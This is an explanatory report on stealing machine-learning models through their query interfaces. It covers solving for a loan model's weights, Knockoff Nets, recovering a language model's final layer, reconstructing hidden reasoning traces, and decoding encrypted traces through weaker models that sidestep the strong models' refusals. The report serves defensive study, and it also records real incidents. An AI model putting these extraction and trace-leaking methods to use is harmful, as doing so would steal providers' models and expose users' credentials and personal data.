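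$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big),\qquad \text{Fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Two equally accurate models can still disagree often. Suppose the bank's model and a copy each predict 80 out of 100 loans correctly. If both are wrong about the same 20 loans, they agree on all 100, and fidelity is 100%. If their errors don't overlap, they agree on only 60, and fidelity is 60%. The rival lender would rather not inherit the bank's mistakes, but a fraudster needs them in his copy because he is looking for bad applications that the bank's model approves.

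For many neural networks, no number of queries will reveal the exact parameters. One common type of artificial neuron passes its input on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If you double every weight leading into such a neuron, along with its bias, and halve every weight leading out, the network's answers stay the same. An attacker can at best recover weights that give identical answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with two layers, using very precise outputs. They also proved that no method can do this with few queries for every network, because a network can behave unusually in a tiny region of its input space. If that region depends on three inputs with 256 possible values each, finding it could take about 17 million queries.

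### Solving for the weights

The bank's model may be much simpler than that. Suppose it is a logistic regression, one of the most popular models for yes-or-no predictions. It uses three fields, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: income, ratio of debt to income, and length of credit history. It multiplies the fields $x$ by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and turns the result into a probability $p$ of repayment:

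$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can calculate the left side of the second equation, the log-odds. The right side is an ordinary linear expression in the secret numbers. There are four of those, three weights and a bias, so the attacker sends four applications:

| Income | Debt ratio | Credit history | Probability returned | Log-odds |
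|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.426 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.846 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.214 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.2 |

When every field is zero, the log-odds equal the bias, −0.3. Each of the other applications changes one field, so subtracting the bias from its log-odds gives that field's weight. The weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the attacker now has the whole model.

He can use any four applications whose equations are independent, including ordinary ones, which would look less odd than an application full of zeros. Rounding the scores hardly helps the bank. If it reported whole percentages (43%, 85%, 21% and 55%), he would still recover every number to within 0.05, and extra queries would reduce the error.

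He can then plan a fraud without contacting the bank again. An applicant whose scaled fields are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 has log-odds of $0.4-0.4+0.2-0.3=-0.1$, a probability of 47.5%. If the bank lends above 50%, the applicant can get the loan by raising his scaled income by just over 0.05. On a scale that runs to 200,000, that means overstating his income by a little more than 10,000.

Because applicants can misstate their income, adversarial training might lower the weight on it, and the fraudster would then have to tell a bigger lie. But the model would still have three weights and a bias, and the same four applications would reveal them. From the weights, he would learn how much each field counts after training, including any that the bank left out of the perturbation set.

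In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that this method needs exactly $d+1$ independent queries for a model with $d$ features. On their datasets it took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities matched the originals' to within a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The cost doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

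Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services that hosted customers' models. They copied one on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes, and another on the BigML service, trained on German credit data, with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The credit model was a decision tree, which sorts applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same score, so it couldn't be copied by solving equations. Because a precise score can identify its group, they instead changed one field at a time to find where each group ended.

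Neural networks take more queries. For a small one with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. When models returned only decisions, without probabilities, extraction took up to 100 times as many queries, but for several kinds of model the copies still agreed with the original on over 99% of the input space. A lender that can hide its scores and limit queries would therefore slow the attacker considerably.

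Copying a model can also help an attacker recover information about its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face from such a model, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr's team copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer. The pictures looked the same as those made from the original.

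### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker can collect a large image classifier's answers and train another network to imitate them, even though nobody can solve the classifier as a set of equations. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced a well-known attack of this kind, Knockoff Nets, in 2019.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes what the attack assumes. The attacker doesn't know the private model's design, its training data, its purpose or even what its output classes mean. He sends it pictures from ImageNet and saves the full list of probabilities that comes back for each one. Then he takes a public network that somebody has already trained on other pictures and trains it further, to reproduce those lists. A standard loss for this is

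$$L=-\sum_{k} f_k(x)\,\log \hat f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the private model gives to class $k$. For each picture, the loss is lowest when the two lists are the same.

The pictures don't have to show what the private model was built to recognise. Suppose the model identifies birds and the attacker sends it a photograph of a teapot. It might return 60% heron and 30% swan, perhaps because of the curved spout. This answer doesn't describe the teapot, but the copy can learn something from it about which shapes count as a heron. It would learn less from the label "heron" alone.

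A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that a re-test of Knockoff Nets against five complex networks confirmed that it works well, even when the copy has a different design from the original. This held when both networks had started from pre-trained ones, so some of the copy's skill may come from that earlier training and not from the private model's answers.

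### How far to trust the success rates

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Few defined a threat model, and some of those that did ran experiments that didn't follow it. Only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with each other, and many papers left out relevant measures of success. A copy with 90% accuracy is much more impressive if the attacker had no real data and sent 1,000 queries than if the attacker had pictures from the same source as the private model's training data and sent a million.

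In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained three private CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels, and attacked each in 180 ways. They varied four conditions one by one: the copy's design, the source of the pictures, how the attacker chose among them, and the number of queries, from 1,000 to 45,000.

The copies reproduced the private models' correct answers much better than their mistakes, so a high fidelity score can be misleading. The best of the three private models was right on 97.14% of test pictures. A copy that matched all its correct answers and none of its mistakes would have a fidelity of 97.14%, but the mistakes are what a fraudster wants. A more accurate private model is also easier to copy with high fidelity because it makes fewer mistakes, and the owner can't avoid this without making the product worse.

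Attackers tended to overestimate how well their copies worked when their pictures were simpler than the private model's training data, and to underestimate it when their pictures were more complex.

But earlier papers had understated the danger in other ways. Attacks that used only artificial pictures had usually needed millions of queries, which an owner might notice. Oliynyk and colleagues made such an attack work with fewer queries than there were pictures in the private model's training data. They also found that attacks were highly effective when the attacker had real pictures of the same general kind as the training data. Only 18% of earlier studies had examined that situation. A rival of our bank is in that situation because it has its own loan records.

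Adversarial training could change how many answers someone needs from a network to copy it, or how good the copy is. Measuring these effects requires experiments that compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

Large language models have far too many parameters for equation solving, but part of their structure shows in their outputs. A language model chooses one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. Before each choice, the model has reduced the prompt $p$ to a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. The hidden size $h$ is usually in the thousands. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ with one row per token, which gives every token a score:

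$$z=W\,g(p)$$

However long the vocabulary is, each list of scores $z$ is a mixture of the same $h$ columns of $W$. A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two shows why this gives $h$ away. Let the columns of $W$ be $(1,0,1,2)$ and $(0,1,1,-1)$, and suppose three prompts produce the internal lists $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$. The scores are then

$$z_1=(1,1,2,1),\quad z_2=(2,1,3,3),\quad z_3=(0,3,3,-3).$$

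An outsider sees only these scores but can work out that $z_3=6z_1-3z_2$. Every further prompt also gives a mixture of $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the outsider concludes that the hidden size is two. In general, the rank of the matrix formed by the lists is the size of the largest set of them in which no list is a mixture of the others.

For a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than $h$ lists and calculates the rank. Rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others, so he sorts the independent directions in the data by size and looks for the point where they suddenly become tiny. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, this method gave 2,047. The same data also reveal $W$, except for an unknown mixing of its columns that no attacker can undo from the outputs alone.

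*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on commercial models, carried out with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens and their log-probabilities, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens to steer the output. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had recovered the scores for every token.

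| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team chose not to extract the layer from the models with estimated costs, to keep the weights secure.

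Adversarial training wouldn't have hidden these sizes, because the developer chooses the hidden size $h$ before training. Training can at most leave some dimensions unused. This seems to have happened in GPT-2 Small, an open model with a nominal hidden size of 768, where the attack found 757.

After a private warning, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest defences such as refusing any request that both adjusts token scores and asks for log-probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination. They also suggest adding fake dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. Each defence has a drawback, since customers had legitimate uses for the features.

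Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical harm in an outsider knowing the last layer, which is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the last layer has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total. The hidden size does give some indication of how large a model is, which companies often keep secret. The study matters mainly because the researchers extracted any precise information at all about the weights of a commercial language model, using features that had seemed harmless.

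### Rebuilding hidden reasoning

Someone copying a language model usually wants its skill at hard problems more than its parameters. A student model gains much more of that skill from training on a stronger model's reasoning traces than from training on its final answers, which is why providers hide the traces and show customers at most a short summary.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether an outsider could make their own usable reasoning traces. The outsider starts with an open reasoning model, whose traces anyone can read, and has it solve 10,000 public problems. Another model condenses each trace into a summary styled like the private model's. The outsider then trains an inversion model to write a full trace from a problem, its summary and its answer.

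Next, he sends 10,000 different problems to the private model and gives its answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a synthetic trace for each problem. Finally, he trains his surrogate, which Zhang and colleagues call the student, on the problems, the traces and the private model's answers.

The synthetic traces can be useful without matching the hidden ones. To measure how close they came, Zhang and colleagues treated DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1 as if it were private. They trained the inversion model on traces from a much weaker model. The inversion model's traces were 81% as long as R1's real ones and scored 53 out of 100 for shared tokens. A model that they had only prompted to guess the traces scored 35.

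Their commercial target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 10,000 queries cost $173.28. The student in this table is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of problems solved on MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming):

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
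|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Weak open model's real traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Synthetic traces, using the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Synthetic traces, using R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |

Hiding the traces worked well against direct training on the private model's outputs. Training on answers alone made the student slightly worse at mathematics and science, and adding the summaries made it much worse. Trace inversion turned the same answers and summaries into useful training data. With the weak open model, the student scored 31.6% on JEEBench, compared with 19.7% when it trained on that model's own traces.

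The gain is smaller when compared with the student's scores without further training. By that measure, synthetic traces made with the weak model's help raised the student's score by two points in mathematics and about three on JEEBench, but lowered it by about three in programming. A student trained on traces made with R1's help did no better on JEEBench than one trained on R1's real traces, which are free. R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so an attacker who has R1 has little reason to copy the private model. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be most useful when the private model is much stronger than any open one.

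The experiment with R1 as the target comes closer to that situation. The student improved from 28.3% to 36.3% on JEEBench using only the weak model's help. R1's real traces would have brought it to 43.7%, so hiding them prevented about half of the possible gain. More queries also helped against GPT-5.4 mini, raising the student's MATH500 score from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

Training a model to refuse requests for its traces, as OpenAI did, wouldn't stop this attacker, because he asks only ordinary problems.

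### Encrypted traces that a weaker model could read

Providers had also protected the traces in a way that left them open to direct theft. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, and storing every customer's traces is expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore encrypted each trace so that the customer couldn't read it, then sent it to the customer's software, which returned it with the next request.

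In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that the providers hadn't tied these encrypted blocks to the conversation, the customer or, in most cases, the model that produced them. Weaker models from the same provider could therefore read a strong model's trace, and some of them had much less protection against requests to disclose it. The researchers recovered traces from models of all three companies this way, without having to overcome the strong models' refusals.

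The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text. But providers report how many reasoning tokens each reply used, and on 120 programming problems the recovered text usually had about that many tokens. This is good evidence that most of each trace was recovered, though it doesn't prove that every word was right.

The flaw also exposed ordinary users, because developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. An automated judge found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 items of personal information. Some of the personal information belonged to fictional people in benchmark tests, but sessions from real users alone contained 62 access keys and 33 passwords. About 5% of all the sessions leaked sensitive information.

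Secrets often got into the traces when a user asked the agent to clean up or anonymise a session, because the model's hidden reasoning listed the items to remove. If a developer at our bank had cleaned a log this way before publishing it, he couldn't have read the hidden reasoning to check it for secrets.

The general remedy is to tie each encrypted block to one customer, one conversation and one model, so that the provider rejects it anywhere else. Anthropic's Fable 5 already had part of this protection, since no other Claude model in the study could use its traces. A provider could also keep the traces on its own servers and give the customer only a reference number. The first option interferes with switching models mid-conversation, which customers like to do, and the second requires expensive storage. Matthew Green, who had reported in May 2026 that blocks worked outside their original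 conversations, said the providers didn't accept that this had security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues reported their results, the providers made changes, and by August 2026 the attack no longer worked.

Refusal training on the strong models did not protect their traces, because a different model could disclose them. Better refusal training wouldn't have helped, and a test that attacked only the strong models would have missed the problem. An owner who wants to keep something secret has to check every model that can read it. Even with the encrypted blocks tied to one model, that model must still be able to read its own earlier reasoning, so Panfilov and colleagues regard encrypted traces as only partly hidden.

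### From partial copies to a whole frontier model

None of these experiments copied a whole frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Equation solving recovered complete models, but only small ones. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer and see no obvious way to reach the next, because the layers below it aren't linear. The best student in the table scored 43.7% on JEEBench, up from 28.3% before it was trained on stolen material. GPT-5.4 mini itself scores 85.1%.

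Zhang and colleagues used at most 25,000 queries, while public collections of training problems contain up to 1.2 million. Their results do not show whether the student would keep improving over that range or level off. Their benchmarks also cover only mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. A student that improves at mathematics may have learned nothing about the private model's knowledge of law, command of other languages or ability to work on a task for hours. Panfilov and colleagues measured how much of each trace they could recover, but not how good a student those traces would produce.

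Academic researchers' failure to copy a whole model is weak evidence that nobody can, because they have small budgets and follow rules that a thief would ignore. A company trying to copy a model can afford many more queries than a university. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competitors of running large-scale distillation campaigns against its models.

Someone copying a model may not want all of its abilities. A rival of our bank who only wants an assistant that answers mortgage questions as well as the bank's does can use every query to ask about mortgages. Experiments on small models and single skills are much better evidence about this kind of copying than about attempts to reproduce everything a frontier model can do.

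## Experiments on whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy

An outsider copies a private model by learning from its answers, and adversarial training changes those answers. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested whether this change makes copying easier, which they believed no one had done before. They built ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same image classifiers, then copied each one with Knockoff Nets, using the same numbers of queries.

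### The same classifier with and without adversarial training

The private models recognised handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures, and street photographs of house numbers (SVHN). To train a model adversarially, Khaled and colleagues altered its training pictures with either a one-step attack or PGD, added the altered copies to the originals, and retrained the model. To copy an SVHN model, the attacker sent it shrunken ImageNet photographs and trained a network of a different design on its outputs.

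This table gives the accuracy of each SVHN model and of its copies, in percent. Strength is the largest change to any pixel in training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training attack | Strength | Private model | Copy, 15,000 queries | Copy, 25,000 | Copy, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.14 | 57.17 | 71.65 | 84.29 |
| One-step | 0.03 | 96.33 | 59.36 | 72.08 | 85.69 |
| One-step | 0.05 | 96.54 | 61.07 | 76.34 | 86.46 |
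| One-step | 0.10 | 96.41 | 62.91 | 78.12 | 86.36 |
| One-step | 0.15 | 96.37 | 61.48 | 75.52 | 84.07 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 96.53 | 59.36 | 72.08 | 84.57 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 96.40 | 63.09 | 75.21 | 86.76 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 96.47 | 65.39 | 76.26 | 85.72 |
| PGD | 0.15 | 96.42 | 62.76 | 74.81 | 84.81 |

With 15,000 queries, all eight adversarially trained models gave better copies than the ordinary one, and the best copy was ahead by 8.2 points. The best of eight overstates the typical lead, which averaged 4.8 points with 15,000 queries, 3.4 with 25,000 and 1.3 with 50,000. At 50,000 queries, one adversarially trained model was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. So adversarial training mostly reduced the number of queries the attacker needed. The attacker's best copy after 25,000 queries reached 78.12%. Matching that by copying the ordinary model would have taken about 38,000 queries, estimated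 by drawing a straight line between that model's results.

The table has no error bars, and all eight comparisons at each budget use the same copy of the ordinary model. If that copy turned out badly, the other copy would look good in all eight. The two models trained at strength 0.03 also have the same accuracy and fidelity, to two decimal places, at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries. Two different networks would very rarely match that closely, which suggests a reporting error.

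Khaled and colleagues also used milder training than the method in the first section. They generated their attacks in advance instead of making new ones in every round. None of their SVHN models lost accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained lost about eight points. Perhaps adding any altered pictures, even ones with random noise, would have made the models easier to copy. The experiment didn't test this, so we can't tell whether robustness itself made the difference.

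### A later test with mixed results

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) returned to the question in *AMULET*, using a software library for measuring the side effects of defences. They repeated each experiment ten times on four datasets: census records, photographs of faces, pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-10. The table shows the fidelity of the copies in percent, by strength of adversarial training. The figures for undefended models come from a separate experiment in the same study.

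| Dataset | Undefended | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.12 | 95.30 | 96.44 | 96.95 | 98.34 |
| Clothes | 92.89 | 92.42 | 94.76 | 95.78 | 96.16 |
| Faces | 94.55 | 87.91 | 89.11 | 90.73 | 99.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.52 | 83.94 | 79.17 | 78.94 | 86.77 |

On three datasets, fidelity rises steadily with the strength of the training, and Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make a model easier to copy. But only five of the 16 adversarially trained settings have higher fidelity than the undefended column, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion. This comparison is rough because the ordinary models in the two experiments weren't equally accurate, though it still casts doubt on any simple rule about how adversarial training affects copying.

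The 99.74% for faces probably means very little. At that strength, the private model's accuracy had fallen to 66%, from 83% without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy had risen from 46% to 60%, even though the attack was twice as strong as in the previous column. A model that gave nearly every face the same answer would produce this pattern, and it would be easy to copy. On CIFAR-10, the private model's accuracy at strength 0.10 was 63% with a margin of 15 points, so the runs behind that average varied widely.

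Census records are the closest of the four to our bank's loan applications. Copies of the census model agreed with the original at least 95% of the time with or without adversarial training, so the defence made little difference to how well a thief could copy it.

Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training might make a model easier to copy by making its decision boundaries more predictable. Suppose the bank's model looked only at income, from 0 to 200,000, and approved everyone above a single cut-off. An outsider could find the cut-off to within 100 using 11 queries, each of which halves the remaining range. If the model had fitted odd cases in its loan records, so that it switched between approving and declining five times across narrow bands of income, the outsider would need several times as many queries. Training against misstated incomes tends to remove these bands, because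 an applicant near the edge of one can cross it by misstating their income slightly.

Adversarial training might also make a model harder to copy. Mądry and colleagues found that a network has to be larger to learn from attacked pictures than from ordinary ones, which suggests that a robust boundary can be more complicated. Which effect is larger may well depend on the data. Waheed and colleagues say that only tests with stronger defences and modern networks could settle whether the rise in fidelity is fundamental or comes from weak training.

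All these copying experiments used classifiers. Waheed and colleagues tested a language model with 3 billion parameters, but for resistance to tampered training data rather than to copying. The argument about boundaries doesn't apply directly to language models, because their adversarial training mainly changes which requests they refuse and should leave their answers to ordinary problems much the same.

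### Copying the robustness as well

Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of adversarially trained models were about as robust as the originals, and more robust than copies of ordinary models. If so, a thief gets the benefit of the owner's expensive training for free. But in explaining this result, they describe the test pictures as crafted to fool the original, so the copies may still be vulnerable to pictures crafted to fool them.

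Other researchers found robustness hard to copy. *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* reports that existing extraction methods lost accuracy or robustness, or overfitted. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, say that most extraction attacks copy a model's accuracy but not its robustness. This makes sense, because a copy can match the original's answer on every picture the attacker sent and still answer differently on slightly altered versions of those pictures.

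Yuan and colleagues therefore chose queries near the boundaries between classes. They started with a picture $x$ and altered it to make their copy $\hat f$ as unsure as possible:

$$x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x H(\hat f(x^{t}))\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

$H$ is the entropy of the copy's probabilities, which is highest when the copy gives every class the same probability. This is a PGD step that increases the copy's entropy instead of its loss and doesn't confine the input to a box. The attacker then queries the private model for the input's label and trains the copy to predict that label. The only gradients he needs are the copy's.

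In a comparison that used pictures from a different dataset, the new queries produced a copy with 49.4% accuracy and 19.6% robust accuracy. Training the copy with ordinary adversarial training gave 34.2% and 22.6%, so the new queries raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.

The full attack used only artificial pictures, made by a generator. The owner of the private CIFAR-10 model hid its weights and probabilities, so the attacker saw only the labels it returned. The copy still reached 77.86% accuracy and 39.51% robust accuracy, compared with 82.57% and 47.91% for the original, which means it kept over 80% of the original's robustness.

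Adversarial training may also make theft harder to prove. An owner can fingerprint a suspected copy by checking whether its decision boundaries match the original's. Waheed and colleagues report that earlier work found these methods fail when adversarial training is involved.

### Attacking the original through its copy

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes how researchers who can only query a model steal it to get full access to a substitute, on which they prepare attacks. With a copy, our bank's fraudster can run PGD on his own computer and send the bank one application instead of 200 nearly identical ones. He could have varied the queries he used to build the copy and spread them over many accounts, so the bank has much less to notice.

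Yuan and colleagues argue that for an attack developed on a copy to work on a robust original, the copy must be robust too. An ordinary copy has weaknesses that adversarial training removed from the original, and PGD will find those weaknesses first because they are the easiest way to raise the copy's loss.

In the CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues in the first section, attacks prepared on a robust substitute did about 60% as much damage as attacks prepared on the network itself, while those prepared on an ordinary substitute did almost none.

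Mądry and colleagues trained these substitutes on the correct labels rather than on the private model's answers, and used data that a thief might not have. A copy trained on the private model's answers might share more of its particular mistakes, or it might be a worse substitute because it is less accurate. Some adversarial training is also so weak that the attacker doesn't need a robust copy. For example, pictures that fooled ordinary networks often fooled the version of Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks.

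Still, a success rate well below that of a direct attack may be enough for fraud. Pictures altered using the robust substitute fooled the network on roughly a quarter of the pictures it had been getting right. If the same rate held for loan applications, a fraudster who sent the bank 20 bad applications, each only once, would get about five approved.

### What robust training reveals about the training data

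The bank also wants to keep its customers' records secret. In membership inference, an outsider who already has a person's details tries to find out whether that person's record was in the training data. If the attack succeeded at our bank, the outsider would learn that the person had borrowed from it.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) explains why adversarial training can make this easier. The training teaches the model to give the same answer throughout a region around each training example, which increases that example's influence on the model. It doesn't guarantee the same consistency around other inputs. The paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD attacks on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of new ones.

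The simplest attack takes one query per record. The outsider sends the record, looks at the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and guesses "member" if it is above some threshold. Song and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of training and new pictures, so

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(\text{share of members flagged}-\text{share of non-members flagged}\big),$$

and blind guessing scores 50%. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 57.4% of the time against the ordinary network and 74.9% against the adversarially trained one. Altering each picture with PGD first raised the second figure only to 75.7%, so keeping the weights private would have prevented very little of this leak.

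More robust models leaked more. The accuracy of that stronger attack rose from 66.5% when training allowed changes of 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. Adversarial training also raised the best attack's accuracy from 55.9% to 68.8% on a set of face photographs, and from 57.1% to 64.5% on pictures of clothes.

But robustness doesn't have to cause a leak. Song and colleagues also tried training methods that give a provable limit on the worst-case loss. On the clothes pictures, attacks on these models were right at most 52.7% of the time, less often than on the ordinary model. The networks had fitted their training data poorly, so they responded similarly to pictures they had been trained on and new ones. This fits a broader conjecture in *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) that overfitting and memorisation cause many of the side effects of defences.

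The 75% figure also makes the danger to most customers look greater than it is. Suppose an outsider has details of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the bank's records, and his test correctly classifies 75% of members and 75% of everyone else. He flags 750 members and 24,750 others, so only about 3% of the people he flags are members. The test is more useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect that a particular person is in the records. Song and colleagues also chose the best possible threshold, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

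The evidence is weaker for other kinds of leak. Waheed and colleagues tried to infer people's race and sex from a model's outputs when neither was among its inputs. On census records, adversarial training raised the attack's accuracy by about two points for each. On images of faces, accuracy for race varied within wide margins, and accuracy for sex fell slightly. They could not conclude that adversarial training has an effect.

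Reconstruction tries to recover the training inputs themselves. Waheed and colleagues tested a version that recovers the average picture of each class, but only on ordinary models. Robust models may be more vulnerable. An attacker who adjusts a blank picture until an ordinary network recognises it as a face may end up with meaningless noise. A robust network resists small amounts of noise, so the attacker may have to produce something closer to a real face. That would reveal what the class looks like, which is most serious when each class is one person.

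If the bank hid its probabilities and returned only decisions, the outsider could still guess that a record is in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. On Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, he would be correct only 56.4% of the time. But if he altered each picture with PGD before sending it, the same rule would be correct 74.7% of the time, because the network resists attacks much better on pictures it trained on. He needs the model's weights to compute these alterations properly. He could use a robust copy instead, though its attacks would be weaker and would probably reveal less.

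## Reports from deployed systems: evasion and copying in practice

In most of these experiments, the researchers built the private model themselves and then attacked it. Companies have also caught people probing and copying products already on sale. Two well-documented cases from 2019 involved security software, and the 2026 disclosures involved large language models.

### Two security products in 2019

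Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to detect malicious files. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber studied how the program turned files into features and found that it was strongly biased towards one video game. They added strings of characters from the game to the end of known malware to make the program classify it as harmless. This worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to stop the program from mistaking them for malware.

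Skylight published on 18 July without first telling Cylance (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). Three days later, Cylance issued a patch that added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The researchers and Cylance disagreed about how bad the flaw had been. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, reports that the method succeeded about 85% of the time for the researchers and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Even at 50%, an attacker whose first file fails can try another. Cylance said it had fixed the problem completely, but CERT expected no easy solution. CERT thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering,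 and advised customers to add other kinds of detection.

Skylight had better access than an outsider attacking our bank would have. Cylance's software ran on customers' computers, so the researchers could study the program itself as well as its outputs.

Researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter using the scores it wrote into email headers. A message sent to a nonexistent address could bounce back to the sender with its scores attached. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the flaw, explains that anyone who collected enough scores could train a copy of the model and learn from it how to write emails that scored well. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the researchers used what they learned to get past the live system.

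Proofpoint considered the flaw minor and rated it 3.7 out of 10. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the copied model was only for spam, and the score in the header was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block anything. Most customers also ran a second engine, which updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a collection of old scores wouldn't describe it. Proofpoint told customers how to prevent the bounces and said they could remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

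Neither vendor mentioned adversarial training in its response, so these cases can't show that it failed. They show that secrecy protected the two models less than their owners might have hoped. Proofpoint could at least stop revealing the scores easily, because email senders didn't need to see them. Our bank and the developers of language models don't have that option.

### What developers and agencies reported in 2026

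Google complained in February that someone had tried to clone its Gemini model by sending it over 100,000 requests in a single campaign. According to The Decoder's coverage, such campaigns aim to extract a model's reasoning steps. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. It returned to the subject in a chapter of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a much longer report on abuse of Claude.

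Two days before that second report, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on copying by Chinese companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed at the end of September. In November, OpenAI also said how many accounts it was acting against, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

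| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Over 100,000 requests to Gemini in one campaign |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, attributed to three companies |
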